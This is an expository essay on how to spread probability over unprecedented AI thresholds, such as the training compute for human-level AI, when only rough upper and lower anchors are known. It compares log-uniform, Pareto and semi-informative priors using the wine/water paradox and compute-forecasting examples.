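# Assigning probabilities to unprecedented AI thresholds when only rough upper and lower anchors are known

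## What an unprecedented AI threshold is and what an anchor can say about it

A threshold is the value of some quantity at which an event first becomes possible. One example is the boiling point of water, which anyone can measure with a thermometer. Several thresholds that matter in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) are harder to find because the event has never happened. Researchers ask how much computation it would take to train a system that matches people at all intellectual work. They also ask how capable an AI system would have to be to take power from humanity if it tried, and how capable AI systems would have to be to automate AI research, with each generation building a better one and people contributing little. The last question is now practical. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun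 to automate more of the work of building themselves.

Anyone who has to estimate an unknown value T usually starts from an anchor, a reference value that helps to place T from below (a) or from above (b). For example, a forecaster may know that one amount of computation proved too little and believe that a far larger amount would be plenty. But b can be many billions of times a, and the forecaster still has to decide how likely T is to fall in each part of that range.

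### Thresholds that nobody has seen crossed

The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* contains a simple model of such cases, meant to help people choose between problems when nobody knows how hard they are. Each problem has a fixed difficulty D. Nothing happens until people have spent D on it, and then it is solved completely, so a plot of success against spending is a single step. The chance of success that people estimate beforehand rises smoothly with spending only because they do not know where the step is. The essay describes the fixed D as a simplification, since resources vary in quality and researchers can be lucky. AI adds a further uncertainty because "matches people at all intellectual work" has no sharp boundary, and two forecasters with different numbers for T may have different events in mind.

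A threshold is unprecedented when nobody has seen it crossed, when the world will cross it only once, and when no class of similar cases gives a frequency for it. The Global Priorities Project contrasts building a machine superintelligence, or an economical fusion reactor, with giving a laptop to every child. The laptop project is hard, but it repeats a known task many times, so a planner can estimate its cost fairly well. Nobody can estimate the cost of the first superintelligence that way, and by the time a second one exists, the question will no longer be of interest.

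Similarity to past cases is a matter of degree. It is always possible to propose a broad class, such as past inventions or all solved research problems, and the essay itself uses a class that broad in the hope of learning something from it. But we lack a class narrow enough that its members are roughly equally difficult. Under the essay's test for this kind of ignorance, a person should not think it more than 30% likely, for any value X, that the answer lies between X and ten times X. The 30% is adjustable, but the test is useful because it rules out some beliefs, including one that at first seems very open-minded.

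### Counting in FLOP

Most of the numbers in this debate are amounts of computation, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a system's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) is one order of magnitude more than 10^25. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. It also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, it grows by an order of magnitude about every 17 months.

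Regulators use the same unit, and often the word "threshold" as well, for limits they set themselves. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule, set one at 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European limit by the end of 2028. Because these values are known, a company can check by arithmetic whether a model exceeds them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a similar proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, in which laboratories would adopt "common limits" and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. A regulator or laboratory may hope that its chosen limit is safely below some dangerous T, but whether that hope is justified depends on how good its estimate of T is.

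A count of FLOP is an imperfect measure of AI progress because better methods get more out of the same computation. Effective compute is meant to correct for this. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software, meaning both algorithms and data. If a new algorithm reaches an old result with a tenth of the computation, then 10^26 FLOP with the new algorithm amount to 10^27 FLOP of effective compute relative to the old one.

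Estimates of how fast the gain grows vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates, and in all of them the computation needed for a fixed result halves every six to eight months. The published estimates in the essay from Epoch AI, however, run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The essay's own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Over three years, the low end of that interval compounds to a factor of 8 and the high end to 125,000. The gain also varies with scale. In one comparison in the essay, a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16.

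Recent models show that raw FLOP can be a poor guide to capability. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models took no more than 10^26 FLOP, including later stages of training. A reply to the post gives the company's wording, which covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". So models at the frontier took at most a fifth of the computation that went into Grok 4.

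A value of T in FLOP therefore means little unless it includes a date for the methods, as in "10^33 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020". Without a date, it becomes outdated within a year or two. The capability that a takeover would require is even harder to specify, because it has no agreed unit. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw language model predicts text and which laboratories now publish. But as Kaplan points out, this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Much of what would make a system dangerous could come from that stage.

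### Proven bounds and rough anchors

The threshold cannot lie beyond an anchor that is a proven bound, but it may well lie beyond a rough anchor, which rests on analogy or judgement.

If somebody has tried an amount a and failed, then a is a proven lower bound on T, provided that the attempt was serious and a success would have been visible. Both conditions cause trouble with AI. The training run at 5×10^26 FLOP did not produce a system that matches people at every kind of intellectual work, but it tested only one recipe, and a better one might have succeeded with the same computation, so the bound is proven only for the methods the developers used. Takeover is even harder to bound. No AI system has taken over, but T is the capability at which a takeover becomes possible, and a system could have that capability and never try, so a year without a takeover is much weaker evidence than a failed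 attempt.

T is the least effort that any route to the event requires, so a route that is sure to work and takes effort b gives an upper bound of b on T. This holds even if the route takes so much effort that nobody would ever use it. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task with a slow, repetitive solution that takes 100,000 units of effort, where a shortcut may or may not exist. Belief should then be spread over the lower values, with a concentration at 100,000, because the task takes that much effort if there is no shortcut.

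The famous example in AI is evolution. Natural selection produced human intelligence, so a sufficiently faithful simulation of it should too, and some forecasters treat the computation this simulation would require as an upper bound for human-level AI. The bound is proven only if the simulation would work and the estimate of its computation is correct. Evolution's success is evidence that the simulation would work, but if the estimate is too low by a few orders of magnitude, b is only a rough anchor.

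Even a sound upper bound does not show how far below it T lies. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates the computation needed to train a model to emulate human reasoning, and treats this as an upper bound because someone may find a way to automate the same reasoning with less computation. To turn the bound into a forecast, it shrinks its distribution towards 10^25 FLOP by a factor of 5/7 on a scale of orders of magnitude, which moves a requirement of 10^32 down to 10^30. This adjustment reflects a judgement that the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, at least while the current approach to AI remains dominant. That judgement may be sensible, but it does not follow from the bound itself.

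Analogies give the rough anchors. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* summarises some of the best known, the "biological anchors" of the researcher Ajeya Cotra. One is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, with a median estimate of 10^27 FLOP. Another, based on training an artificial neural network, gives between 10^32 and 10^37 FLOP. A machine might need far more computation than a child because it starts without whatever evolution has built into the brain, or less if engineers find a better way to learn. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether T is above or below 10^27 FLOP, and the largest known training run is already within a factor of two of that figure.

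### Two ways to spread probability over a gap

A credence is a degree of confidence expressed as a probability. Turning a feeling into such a number is imprecise, and Karnofsky is unusually open about how he does it in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. On most topics, if he would be "mildly surprised" if something failed to happen, he gives it a 60–65% chance of happening. He lowered this to 50% for transformative AI by 2060 because so large a claim carries a burden of proof, and he could sympathise with anyone between 25% and 75%. The essay uses anchors to identify which credences would be hard to defend rather than to select a single one.

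A prior is the probability distribution that someone holds before taking the evidence in question into account. It divides 100% among all the possible values of T. Suppose a forecaster knows only that 10^23 FLOP are certainly too few and 10^43 FLOP are certainly enough. The obvious approach is to spread the probability evenly, but the forecaster must first decide what to spread it evenly over.

One possible prior spreads probability evenly over a linear scale from zero to 10^43. If that scale were a ruler one metre long, the mark for 10^42 would be ten centimetres from the left end, so the top order of magnitude would take up the other ninety centimetres and get 90% of the probability. The mark for 10^41 would be at one centimetre, and the mark for 10^33, which is ten orders of magnitude from each anchor, would be a ten-billionth of a metre from the end, about the width of an atom. A forecaster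 with this prior is 99% sure that T lies within a factor of a hundred of the largest value allowed, and would give odds of ten billion to one against its lying below 10^33. That is a lot of confidence for someone who knows only the two anchors. The prior also fails the 30% test by a wide margin.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal factors. The same metre now runs from 10^23 to 10^43, each of the twenty orders of magnitude takes up five centimetres, and an even spread gives each of them 5%. The chance that T lies below 10^33 is one half. In general, for any value z between the anchors,

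P(T ≤ z) = log(z/a) / log(b/a),

which is the share of the orders of magnitude in the gap that lie below z. For z = 10^27 that makes 4 out of 20, or 20%; on the linear scale the same event has a probability of about one in ten quadrillion. The logarithmic spread passes the 30% test comfortably, as it will whenever the gap is wider than three and a third orders of magnitude.

Both forecasters would say they treat all the possibilities alike, yet their probabilities that T is below 10^33 differ by a factor of five billion. Most people who see both scales prefer the logarithmic one, but that preference needs a reason, and the two anchors do not obviously provide one.

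There are three main ways to handle the gap between the anchors a and b. The log-uniform prior gives every order of magnitude between a and b the same probability. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent one person's belief, so that each event gets a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure. An elicitation protocol is a fixed procedure for drawing a distribution out of experts and combining their answers, and it assumes that experts know something about T beyond the two anchors. Which of them is right depends on whether knowing only a and b justifies any particular distribution between them.

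## Arguments for spreading probability evenly over orders of magnitude

The log-uniform prior has a simple formula. Its density, the probability per FLOP at a value x, is

p(x) = 1 / (x ln(b/a)) for x between a and b,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The density falls as x grows, so a single FLOP near 10^25 gets a tenth of the probability of a single FLOP near 10^24. But the stretch from 10^25 to 10^26 contains ten times as many FLOP as the stretch from 10^24 to 10^25, and the two stretches come out equal. Adding up the density from a to x gives the familiar share of the orders of magnitude below x, P(T ≤ x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a), which reaches one half at the median, x = √(ab). The mean is (b − a)/ln(b/a). For anchors of 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP that is about 2×10^41, eight orders of magnitude above the median, and the prior gives T only an 8% chance of exceeding it. A forecaster who holds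 this prior and is asked what value to "expect" should therefore say which of the two they are giving. The mean also depends almost entirely on the upper anchor. If b rises tenfold, so does the mean, while the median rises by a factor of about three.

These formulas describe the prior but give no reason to hold it. The best-known reasons come from statistics, where people faced the same choice of scale long before it came up for AI.

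### A prior that does not depend on the units

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a density proportional to 1/x for any unknown quantity that must be positive. According to Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, his main argument was that this density keeps its form when the quantity is raised to a power. Some methods of measuring the charge of an electron give e and others give e², and a physicist's state of ignorance should not depend on which method the laboratory uses. If y = x^m, then dy/y = m dx/x, so a density proportional to 1/x becomes a density proportional to 1/y. A flat density over e does not give a flat density over e².

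Jeffreys also observed that 1/x is the only power law that puts infinite weight both below and above any chosen value. The ratio of the two weights is then undetermined, which he thought was right for someone who knows nothing about the quantity. Robert and colleagues call this argument indefensible. It also wouldn't help with AI thresholds, because the upper and lower anchors make both weights finite.

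*On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions* asks why a prior should be invariant under these particular transformations. The physicist Edwin Jaynes gave an answer in *Prior Probabilities* (1968). He accepted that no prior can keep its form under every change of variable, and asked instead which changes leave a person's state of knowledge the same. Two people with the same information should hold the same prior. If changing the units makes a problem look different to someone, that person already knew something about its absolute scale.

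The derivation takes a few lines. Jaynes imagines two observers whose watches run at different rates, so that they express the same physical constant in different units. For a threshold, let one observer count in FLOP and the other in a unit that turns every value x into qx. Call their densities f and g. Both describe the same T, so they must give the same probability to the same event:

f(x) = q g(qx).

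Jaynes then claims that both observers are completely ignorant and therefore in the same state of knowledge, which makes f and g the same function:

f(x) = q f(qx), for every positive q.

Setting x = 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q. So f is proportional to 1/x, and no other density will do.

The weak step is the claim that the two observers have the same state of knowledge. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2006) points out that they know how their units relate. If one measures in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that the second number will be sixty times the first, so their situations differ. Norton allows that Jaynes may be right to think this difference too slight to matter, but that is a judgement of plausibility, and the derivation needs a strict symmetry.

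Jaynes adds that a quantity should be a scale parameter, not just positive, to receive the 1/x prior. A scale parameter stretches or shrinks the distribution of some data, as a standard deviation does, but an unprecedented threshold has no such data. The 1/x prior is also called the "Jeffreys prior", a name statisticians use as well for a general method that computes a prior from the way the data arise. *Optimal prior for Bayesian inference in a constrained parameter space* (2017) warns that people sometimes wrongly give this name to any flat prior on a logarithm. The general method does produce the 1/x prior for a scale parameter, but it can't be applied to a threshold that nobody has seen crossed, so the case for 1/x has to rest on symmetry alone.

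### What changes once there are anchors

The density 1/x has an infinite total if x can be any positive number, because there are infinitely many orders of magnitude and each gets the same share. It therefore cannot be anyone's actual belief. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* treats it as the limit of an ordinary prior that extends several orders of magnitude around the values of interest. Anchors solve the problem because the density can be cut off at a and b and rescaled to a total of one. The result is the log-uniform prior, which *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) calls a truncated Jeffreys distribution.

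But the anchors also undermine the argument that produced the curve. Someone who knows that T lies between 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP knows something about the absolute scale of the problem, and so is not completely ignorant by Jaynes's definition. The two observers also now have different numbers, since one has anchors of 10^23 and 10^43, and the other, who counts in units of 10^15 FLOP, has anchors of 10^8 and 10^28. One can therefore require at most that they apply the same rule to their different anchors and reach the same answers, not that they hold the same function of x.

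A flat prior between the anchors meets that demand. It gives a 10% chance that T is below 10^42 FLOP. The observer with the larger unit, whose anchors are 10^8 and 10^28, gets a 10% chance that T is below 10^27, which is the same amount of computation. In symbols, the density 1/(b − a) on the range from a to b becomes 1/(qb − qa) on the range from qa to qb, which is still flat. Every rule that uses only the ratios x/a and b/a gives consistent answers in all units, including rules whose density peaks in the middle or that put nearly all the probability at one end. So once a and b are given, 1/x no longer follows from the argument from units.

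Jaynes avoids this problem by treating 1/x as a description of the state before the anchors are known. Learning that a < T < b then only cuts the curve off at both ends. He concedes that complete ignorance of scale is an idealisation, since nobody is indifferent between the size of an atom and the size of a galaxy, but he holds that the form of the prior carries over to the range where the ignorance is real. An AI forecaster who follows this argument derives a belief from a state of complete ignorance that the forecaster was never in.

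Jeffreys's older argument about powers is stronger here. Suppose that developers enlarge a model and its training data in proportion, so that computation grows as the square of the model's size. One forecaster spreads probability evenly over FLOP and gives T a 10% chance of being below 10^42. Another spreads it evenly over model size, with the corresponding anchors, and gives the same event a 32% chance. The log-uniform prior gives 95% in both cases, because squaring a quantity doubles every distance on a logarithmic scale and so preserves their proportions. This consistency is a reason to prefer the log-uniform prior to the flat one, but not to every alternative, because a bell-shaped curve centred on the middle of the logarithmic scale is also consistent in this way.

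### Wine and water

The principle of indifference says that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favor one over another. The mathematician Richard von Mises attacked it in 1928 with a puzzle about a mixture of wine and water, and philosophers have argued over the puzzle ever since. Parker and Jeynes (2023) quote Jeffrey Mikkelson's version in *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox*. A liquid contains only wine and water, and the ratio of wine to water is between 1/3 and 3. What is the probability that the ratio is at most 2?

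If every ratio of wine to water from 1/3 to 3 is equally likely, the probability that the ratio is at most 2 is 5/3 divided by 8/3, or 0.625. But one could equally well spread probability evenly over the ratio of water to wine, which also lies between 1/3 and 3. The same event is then a ratio of at least 1/2, and its probability is 5/2 divided by 8/3, or 0.9375. An even spread over the proportion of wine in the glass, which runs from 1/4 to 3/4, gives 0.833, because a ratio of 2 corresponds to a proportion of 2/3. The log-uniform prior gives ln 6/ln 9, or 0.815.

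| Probability spread evenly over | Chance that wine : water is at most 2 | Chance that wine : water is at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of wine to water | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Ratio of water to wine | 0.9375 | 0.75 |
| Proportion of wine | 0.833 | 0.5 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 0.815 | 0.5 |

This disagreement arises over a range of less than one order of magnitude. A threshold can also be expressed as a ratio or its inverse, with T as the number of FLOP per system and 1/T as the number of systems per FLOP. If the anchors are twenty orders of magnitude apart, an even spread over T makes it almost certain that T is above 10^33, while an even spread over 1/T makes it almost certain that T is below 10^33.

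The last column of the table shows what is wrong with two of the answers. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" leaves the puzzle and its range unchanged, so a person should hold the same beliefs about the ratio of wine to water as about the ratio of water to wine. The glass is therefore as likely to hold more wine as more water. An even spread over either ratio breaks this rule.

Norton trusts this symmetry more than a change of units. Swapping the labels twice restores the original description, and every feature of one description appears in the other, so no reason for treating them differently could exist. He adds that the puzzle has to be set up with care. In von Mises's original the ratio ran from 1:1 to 2:1, and there the swap produces a different problem. For a range such as 1/2 to 2, or 1/3 to 3, the symmetry becomes an equation for the density p:

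(1/x) p(1/x) = x p(x).

A constant density does not satisfy the symmetry equation. The density proportional to 1/x does, since both sides are then constant, but the equation does not single out this log-uniform prior. Norton, who argues more broadly that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution, shows in a footnote how to construct other densities that satisfy it. One can draw any curve for the ratios above 1, use the equation to fill in the ratios below 1, and rescale the total to one. The even spread over the proportion of wine is one such density.

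The symmetry implies a one-half chance that the ratio is at most 1, but it does not determine how the other half of the probability is distributed between 1 and 3. The chance that the ratio is at most 2 could therefore be anywhere from close to one half, if nearly all of that remaining probability lies just below 3, to close to 1, if nearly all of it lies just above 1.

Several authors have tried to reach a single answer by adding to the symmetry argument. Mikkelson treats the amounts of wine and water as primary facts and their ratio as derived from them, which leads to an even spread over proportions and an answer of 5/6. This is sensible when one description is plainly more basic than the others. It is harder to apply to an AI threshold, where computation, model size, money and time could each be considered the basic quantity.

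Burock (2005), in *Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox*, offers several further solutions and concludes that a probability has no meaning apart from its sample space, the full set of possibilities over which it is defined. One of his proposals treats the ratio and its inverse together. The possible pairs form a curve, and an even spread along the length of that curve gives a probability of 0.764. This method treats wine and water alike, since swapping them only flips the curve over. But it is unclear why length along a curve should measure ignorance, and Burock's conclusion suggests that the choice of sample space has to come from somewhere else.

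Parker and Jeynes use Benford's law, the observation that in many real-world datasets the leading digit is more often small than large. They multiply the ratio by three, so that it runs from 1 to 9, and assume a density that falls exponentially. They set the steepness so that the densities at 1 and 9 are in the same proportion as the frequencies Benford's law gives for those digits. Their answer is 0.816, close to the log-uniform figure, although their curve is different and has a median ratio of 1.114.

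They state that the inverse ratio has the same median, as the swap would require, but this cannot be true. If the ratio of wine to water is equally likely to be above or below 1.114, then the ratio of water to wine is equally likely to be above or below 0.898. Their method gives the same event a probability of 0.816 when applied to the original ratio and 0.869 when applied to the inverse, so the paradox returns.

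Parker and Jeynes report that Michael Deakin, in a reply to Mikkelson and Burock, concluded that the problem as posed has no single answer and that any value from 1/2 to 1 is admissible. This is the same range that the swap leaves open. Parker and Jeynes think the problem is better posed than that, but given the trouble with their own solution, Deakin's conclusion seems right, and anyone who wants a single number has to add an assumption.

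### Three conditions that single out the log-uniform prior

The best candidate for such an assumption concerns what happens when an anchor moves. The argument below is a reconstruction that combines the cutting-off Jaynes uses with the kind of symmetry Norton trusts, though neither of them puts it in this form. It places three conditions on a rule for turning any pair of anchors into a prior.

**Truncation.** If a forecaster learns only that T exceeds some value z, they should rule out the values up to z and leave the relative odds of the rest unchanged. The result should match the prior that the rule would have given with z as the lower anchor. The same should hold for the upper anchor when the forecaster learns only that T lies below some value.

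A rule that centers a bell-shaped curve between the anchors can give two forecasters with the same information different probabilities, depending on the order in which they learned it. With anchors of 10^23 and 10^43, the curve peaks at 10^33. If a forecaster then learns that the threshold is above 10^33 and removes everything below it, the remaining curve is highest at 10^33 and falls from there. A forecaster who starts with anchors of 10^33 and 10^43 gets a curve that peaks at 10^38. To avoid this disagreement, the rule must use a single curve g(x) for every pair of anchors a and b, cut off at a and b and rescaled.

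**Units.** The rule should give the same answers in every unit. For a single curve this is a strong demand, because moving along the curve by a given factor must change its height by the same proportion everywhere. If g falls by a factor of five between 10^24 and 10^25, it must also fall by a factor of five between 10^40 and 10^41. Only power laws behave this way, so

g(x) = x^(−k)

for some fixed exponent k. The flat prior is the case k = 0, the log-uniform prior is k = 1, and an even spread over 1/T is k = 2.

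The threshold T is larger than the lower anchor a by an unknown factor, T/a, and the upper anchor b is larger than T by another, b/T. If nothing distinguishes these two factors, the forecaster should hold the same belief about each, so replacing x by ab/x should leave the prior unchanged. In the wine and water problem, where the range runs from 1/3 to 3, this replacement is x → 1/x. If T has a density proportional to x^(−k), then y = ab/T has a density proportional to y^(k−2). The two densities agree only if −k = k − 2, which gives k = 1.

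So only the log-uniform prior meets all three conditions. The even spread over the proportion of wine satisfies Norton's equation but not all three conditions. Its density in the ratio x is proportional to 1/(1 + x)², which is not a power law, and it changes if someone measures the wine in pints and the water in litres.

The condition on units is not needed if the swap applies to every pair of anchors. The swap alone puts the median at √(ab), so with anchors of 10^23 and 10^43, T is equally likely to lie above or below 10^33. If the forecaster then learns that T is below 10^33, the anchors become 10^23 and 10^33 by truncation, and the swap puts the new median at 10^28. The ranges from 10^23 to 10^28 and from 10^28 to 10^33 therefore each had a probability of one quarter before the forecaster learned this, and the same argument applies to the upper half. Repeated halving gives equal probability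 to equal stretches of the logarithmic scale, however short.

This version is easier to follow, and it shows that the argument depends mostly on the swap. Truncation is hard to reject when the anchors are proven bounds and the only new information is that T exceeds z. The swap is easier to doubt. For AI, the lower anchor typically comes from failed attempts and the upper one from an inefficient route, and discovering further routes can only lower T. A forecaster who accounts for this has a reason to treat the distance above a differently from the distance below b, so Norton's strict symmetry no longer holds.

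One could instead compare differences rather than factors, and treat the number of FLOP by which T exceeds a like the number by which it falls short of b. This swap replaces x by a + b − x, is equally a symmetry, and puts the median halfway between the anchors on the linear scale. Repeated halving then produces the flat prior by the same steps. The flat prior satisfies truncation and works in any unit, so choosing between the two priors requires choosing whether to compare factors or differences.

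The rival swap makes T as likely to lie below 10^33 FLOP as to lie within 10^33 FLOP of the upper anchor. Few people would accept this, because the first range covers ten orders of magnitude, while the second requires T to match 10^43 to one part in ten billion, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. But this objection relies on knowing what kind of quantity T is. Requirements for computation are products of several factors, such as the size of a model and the number of examples it sees, and a better algorithm divides the total instead of subtracting a fixed amount from it. These facts are a good reason to compare thresholds by ratio, and the forecaster has to know them in addition to a and b.

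## How the estimate should change while the threshold is not reached

A prior between two anchors describes what a forecaster believes before anyone has tried to reach the threshold. Each serious attempt that fails rules out part of the range, and the forecaster has to move that part's probability elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, which treats difficulty as fixed but unknown, gives a simple rule for doing this.

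### The box model

Cotton-Barratt argues that if someone does not know even the order of magnitude of T, their beliefs should form a wide, smooth curve on a logarithmic scale, probably with a single peak. Drawing the exact curve would take a lot of work, so he replaces it with a box that is flat between a lowest plausible value a and a highest plausible value b, and zero elsewhere. This is the log-uniform prior again, but he defends it as a convenient approximation and does not claim that ignorance requires it. In his illustration, the box is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. It is least accurate at the edges, where it drops straight to zero while a real person's probabilities would tail off gradually.

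The chance of success by z is again ln(z/a) / ln(b/a), so every doubling of effort inside the box has the same chance of being the one that works. Now suppose that effort has reached z without success, and that a success would have been visible. The forecaster removes everything below z. The part that remains had a prior probability of ln(b/z) / ln(b/a), and dividing by this brings the total back to one. The chance of success from the next unit of effort is then

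1 / (z ln(b/z)).

As z grows, each additional FLOP is a smaller step on the logarithmic scale, which lowers the chance that it reaches the threshold. But the remaining range also shrinks, which raises that chance. The first effect is stronger until z reaches about 37% of b. An order of magnitude has the same length anywhere on the logarithmic scale, so only the shrinking range affects its chance, and each order of magnitude that passes without success makes success in the next one more likely.

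With anchors of 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP, the next four orders of magnitude initially hold 4/20 of the probability, or 20%. If the threshold T has not been reached by 10^33 FLOP, the next four hold 4/10, or 40%. If it has not been reached by 10^39 FLOP, the last four hold 4/4, and the forecaster is certain that T lies within them.

The forecaster ends up at 100% because the prior gave no probability to values above 10^43. The failures only ruled out values below 10^39 and left the relative odds of all higher values unchanged. With an upper anchor of 10^53, the same failures would give the four orders of magnitude from 10^39 to 10^43 a probability of 4/14, or 29%. The choice between these two anchors makes little difference at the start, when the figures are 20% and 13%, but a large difference later.

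If b is a proven bound, 100% is the right answer. If b is a rough anchor, failure across sixteen orders of magnitude should make the forecaster doubt it, but the box gives values above b zero probability, and no amount of updating can raise that. For AI the effect is still modest. If the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, counts as a failure, 16.3 orders of magnitude remain, and there is a 25% chance that the threshold lies in the next four.

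Cotton-Barratt warns that the box is also a poor model when a slow but certain method puts a spike of probability at b. A simulation of evolution would be such a method if it worked. Failures remove probability from the box but not from the spike, so the spike eventually holds most of the probability. Suppose a forecaster puts half the probability on a spike at 10^43 and spreads the other half over the box. If attempts up to 10^39 fail, the box has 10 of its 50 percentage points left and the spike still has 50. The chance that T is below 10^42 is then 7.5/60, or 12.5%, compared with 75% without the spike.

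The formula also assumes that people learn nothing from an attempt except that it failed. Cotton-Barratt points out that we can tell another $100 today will not produce a fusion reactor today without knowing how hard fusion power is. A reader's comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 post that applies the same model to charitable causes, gives the example of a COVID vaccine. The box treats an increase in spending from $1 million to $2 million like one from $100 billion to $200 billion, even though $2 million could never pay for getting doses to billions of people. AI developers also learn a lot from a training run that falls short of T, such as which tasks the system still cannot do, and this can be a reason to move probability towards or away from the next order of magnitude.

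### The Pareto distribution

One way to avoid the false certainty is to do without an upper anchor. A density of 1/x would then have an infinite total, so the density has to fall slightly faster, in proportion to x^(−1−α) for some positive α. After failure up to z, this gives

P(T > x) = (z/x)^α for every x above z,

which is called a Pareto distribution. The chance of success from the next unit of effort is α/z. The box gives the same chance when α equals 1/ln(b/z), so it behaves like a Pareto distribution whose α keeps rising, from 0.02 at 10^23 to 0.11 at 10^39 and without limit as z approaches 10^43.

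In a true Pareto distribution α is fixed, and the chance that T lies in the next four orders of magnitude is always 1 − 10^(−4α). This is 20% if α is 0.024 and 99.99% if α is 1, however long the failures have gone on. The forecaster no longer needs b but now needs α, which is harder to picture. Cotton-Barratt sees no obvious way to derive α from first principles and hopes to estimate it from a very broad class of problems that people have solved. Leaving out unsolved problems would tend to make the estimate of α too high.

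Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, proposed this distribution for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at all intellectual work. They applied it to time instead of effort, and to an event that comes before AGI. Instead of predicting when AI takes off, they predict "when it will start taxiing to the runway" (quoted in *New Paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), meaning when people will have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI requires. This partly answers the fusion objection, because a forecaster may be able to see that AGI will not arrive this month and still have no idea whether the insight that makes it predictable will arrive this month.

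According to the notice, a Pareto distribution favors short-term strategies much more than a less skewed distribution with the same median would. It has a very long tail, and to keep the same median it must also put a lot of probability on the near future.

### Laplace's rule and semi-informative priors

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) also uses no upper anchor. It treats the development of AGI as a series of trials, each with the same unknown probability of success. The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats every value of that probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After N failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + 2).

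Davidson first counts each calendar year as a trial, starting in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth founded the field of AI. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the next year had a chance of 1/66. The chance that all sixteen trials up to 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

He rejects this figure because the rule, applied from 1956, gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which is far too optimistic for such an ambitious project. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London tower that had stood for 19 years. The rule gives it a 1 in 21 chance of collapsing within the next year. In both cases, the rule leaves out what people know before the first trial.

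Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, which he writes as 1/N. A further number, v, controls how strongly failures change the estimate. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson calls v the number of "virtual successes", because it acts like a number of successes observed before the trials began, and he prefers values between 0.5 and 1. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, fifty failures lower the estimate to 1/150 with v = 1 and to 1/600 with v = 0.1. He considers the drop to 1/600 too large, because the fifty failures were not very surprising.

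The first-trial probability matters most, and he estimates it from the history of other hard projects. He lists eleven major achievements of science and engineering, with a median completion time of 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1/170 chance per year of being resolved. He chooses a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, and describes all these arguments as fairly weak.

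With a starting value of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. The 64 failures lower this figure only slightly, since they would not surprise anyone who expected AGI to take centuries. With 1/1000, the chance is 1.5%, and ignoring the failures altogether would raise it only to 1.6%. So a forecaster who cites decades of failure as the reason AGI is very unlikely to come soon is mostly relying on an initial belief that AGI would be very hard to develop.

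Davidson also gets an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 when he defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done, and 15% when he defines it as a 1% increase in the computation used in the largest training run. He combines the three definitions, allows some probability that AGI is impossible, and arrives at a central estimate of 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

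These numbers take into account only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020, and deliberately leave out what AI systems can do. Some of the inputs are also out of date. In his conservative scenario, the largest training run of 2036 costs $100 million, which at his assumed prices buys about 6.5×10^26 FLOP. The largest known run has already used nearly that much compute.

We can compare the three rules by treating each order of magnitude of FLOP as one trial and setting each rule to give a 20% chance of reaching the threshold within the first four trials. With v = 1, Davidson's rule then requires a first-trial probability of 1/17.

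| Chance that T lies in the next four orders of magnitude | At 10^23 FLOP | After failure up to 10^33 | After failure up to 10^39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform prior with b = 10^43 | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Pareto distribution with α = 0.024 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Trials with a first-trial probability of 1/17 | 20% | 13% | 11% |

The same failures raise the estimate under the log-uniform prior, leave it unchanged under the Pareto distribution and lower it under Davidson's rule. All three follow the laws of probability, so the difference comes from the beliefs held before the first attempt, mainly about whether T has a known upper limit.

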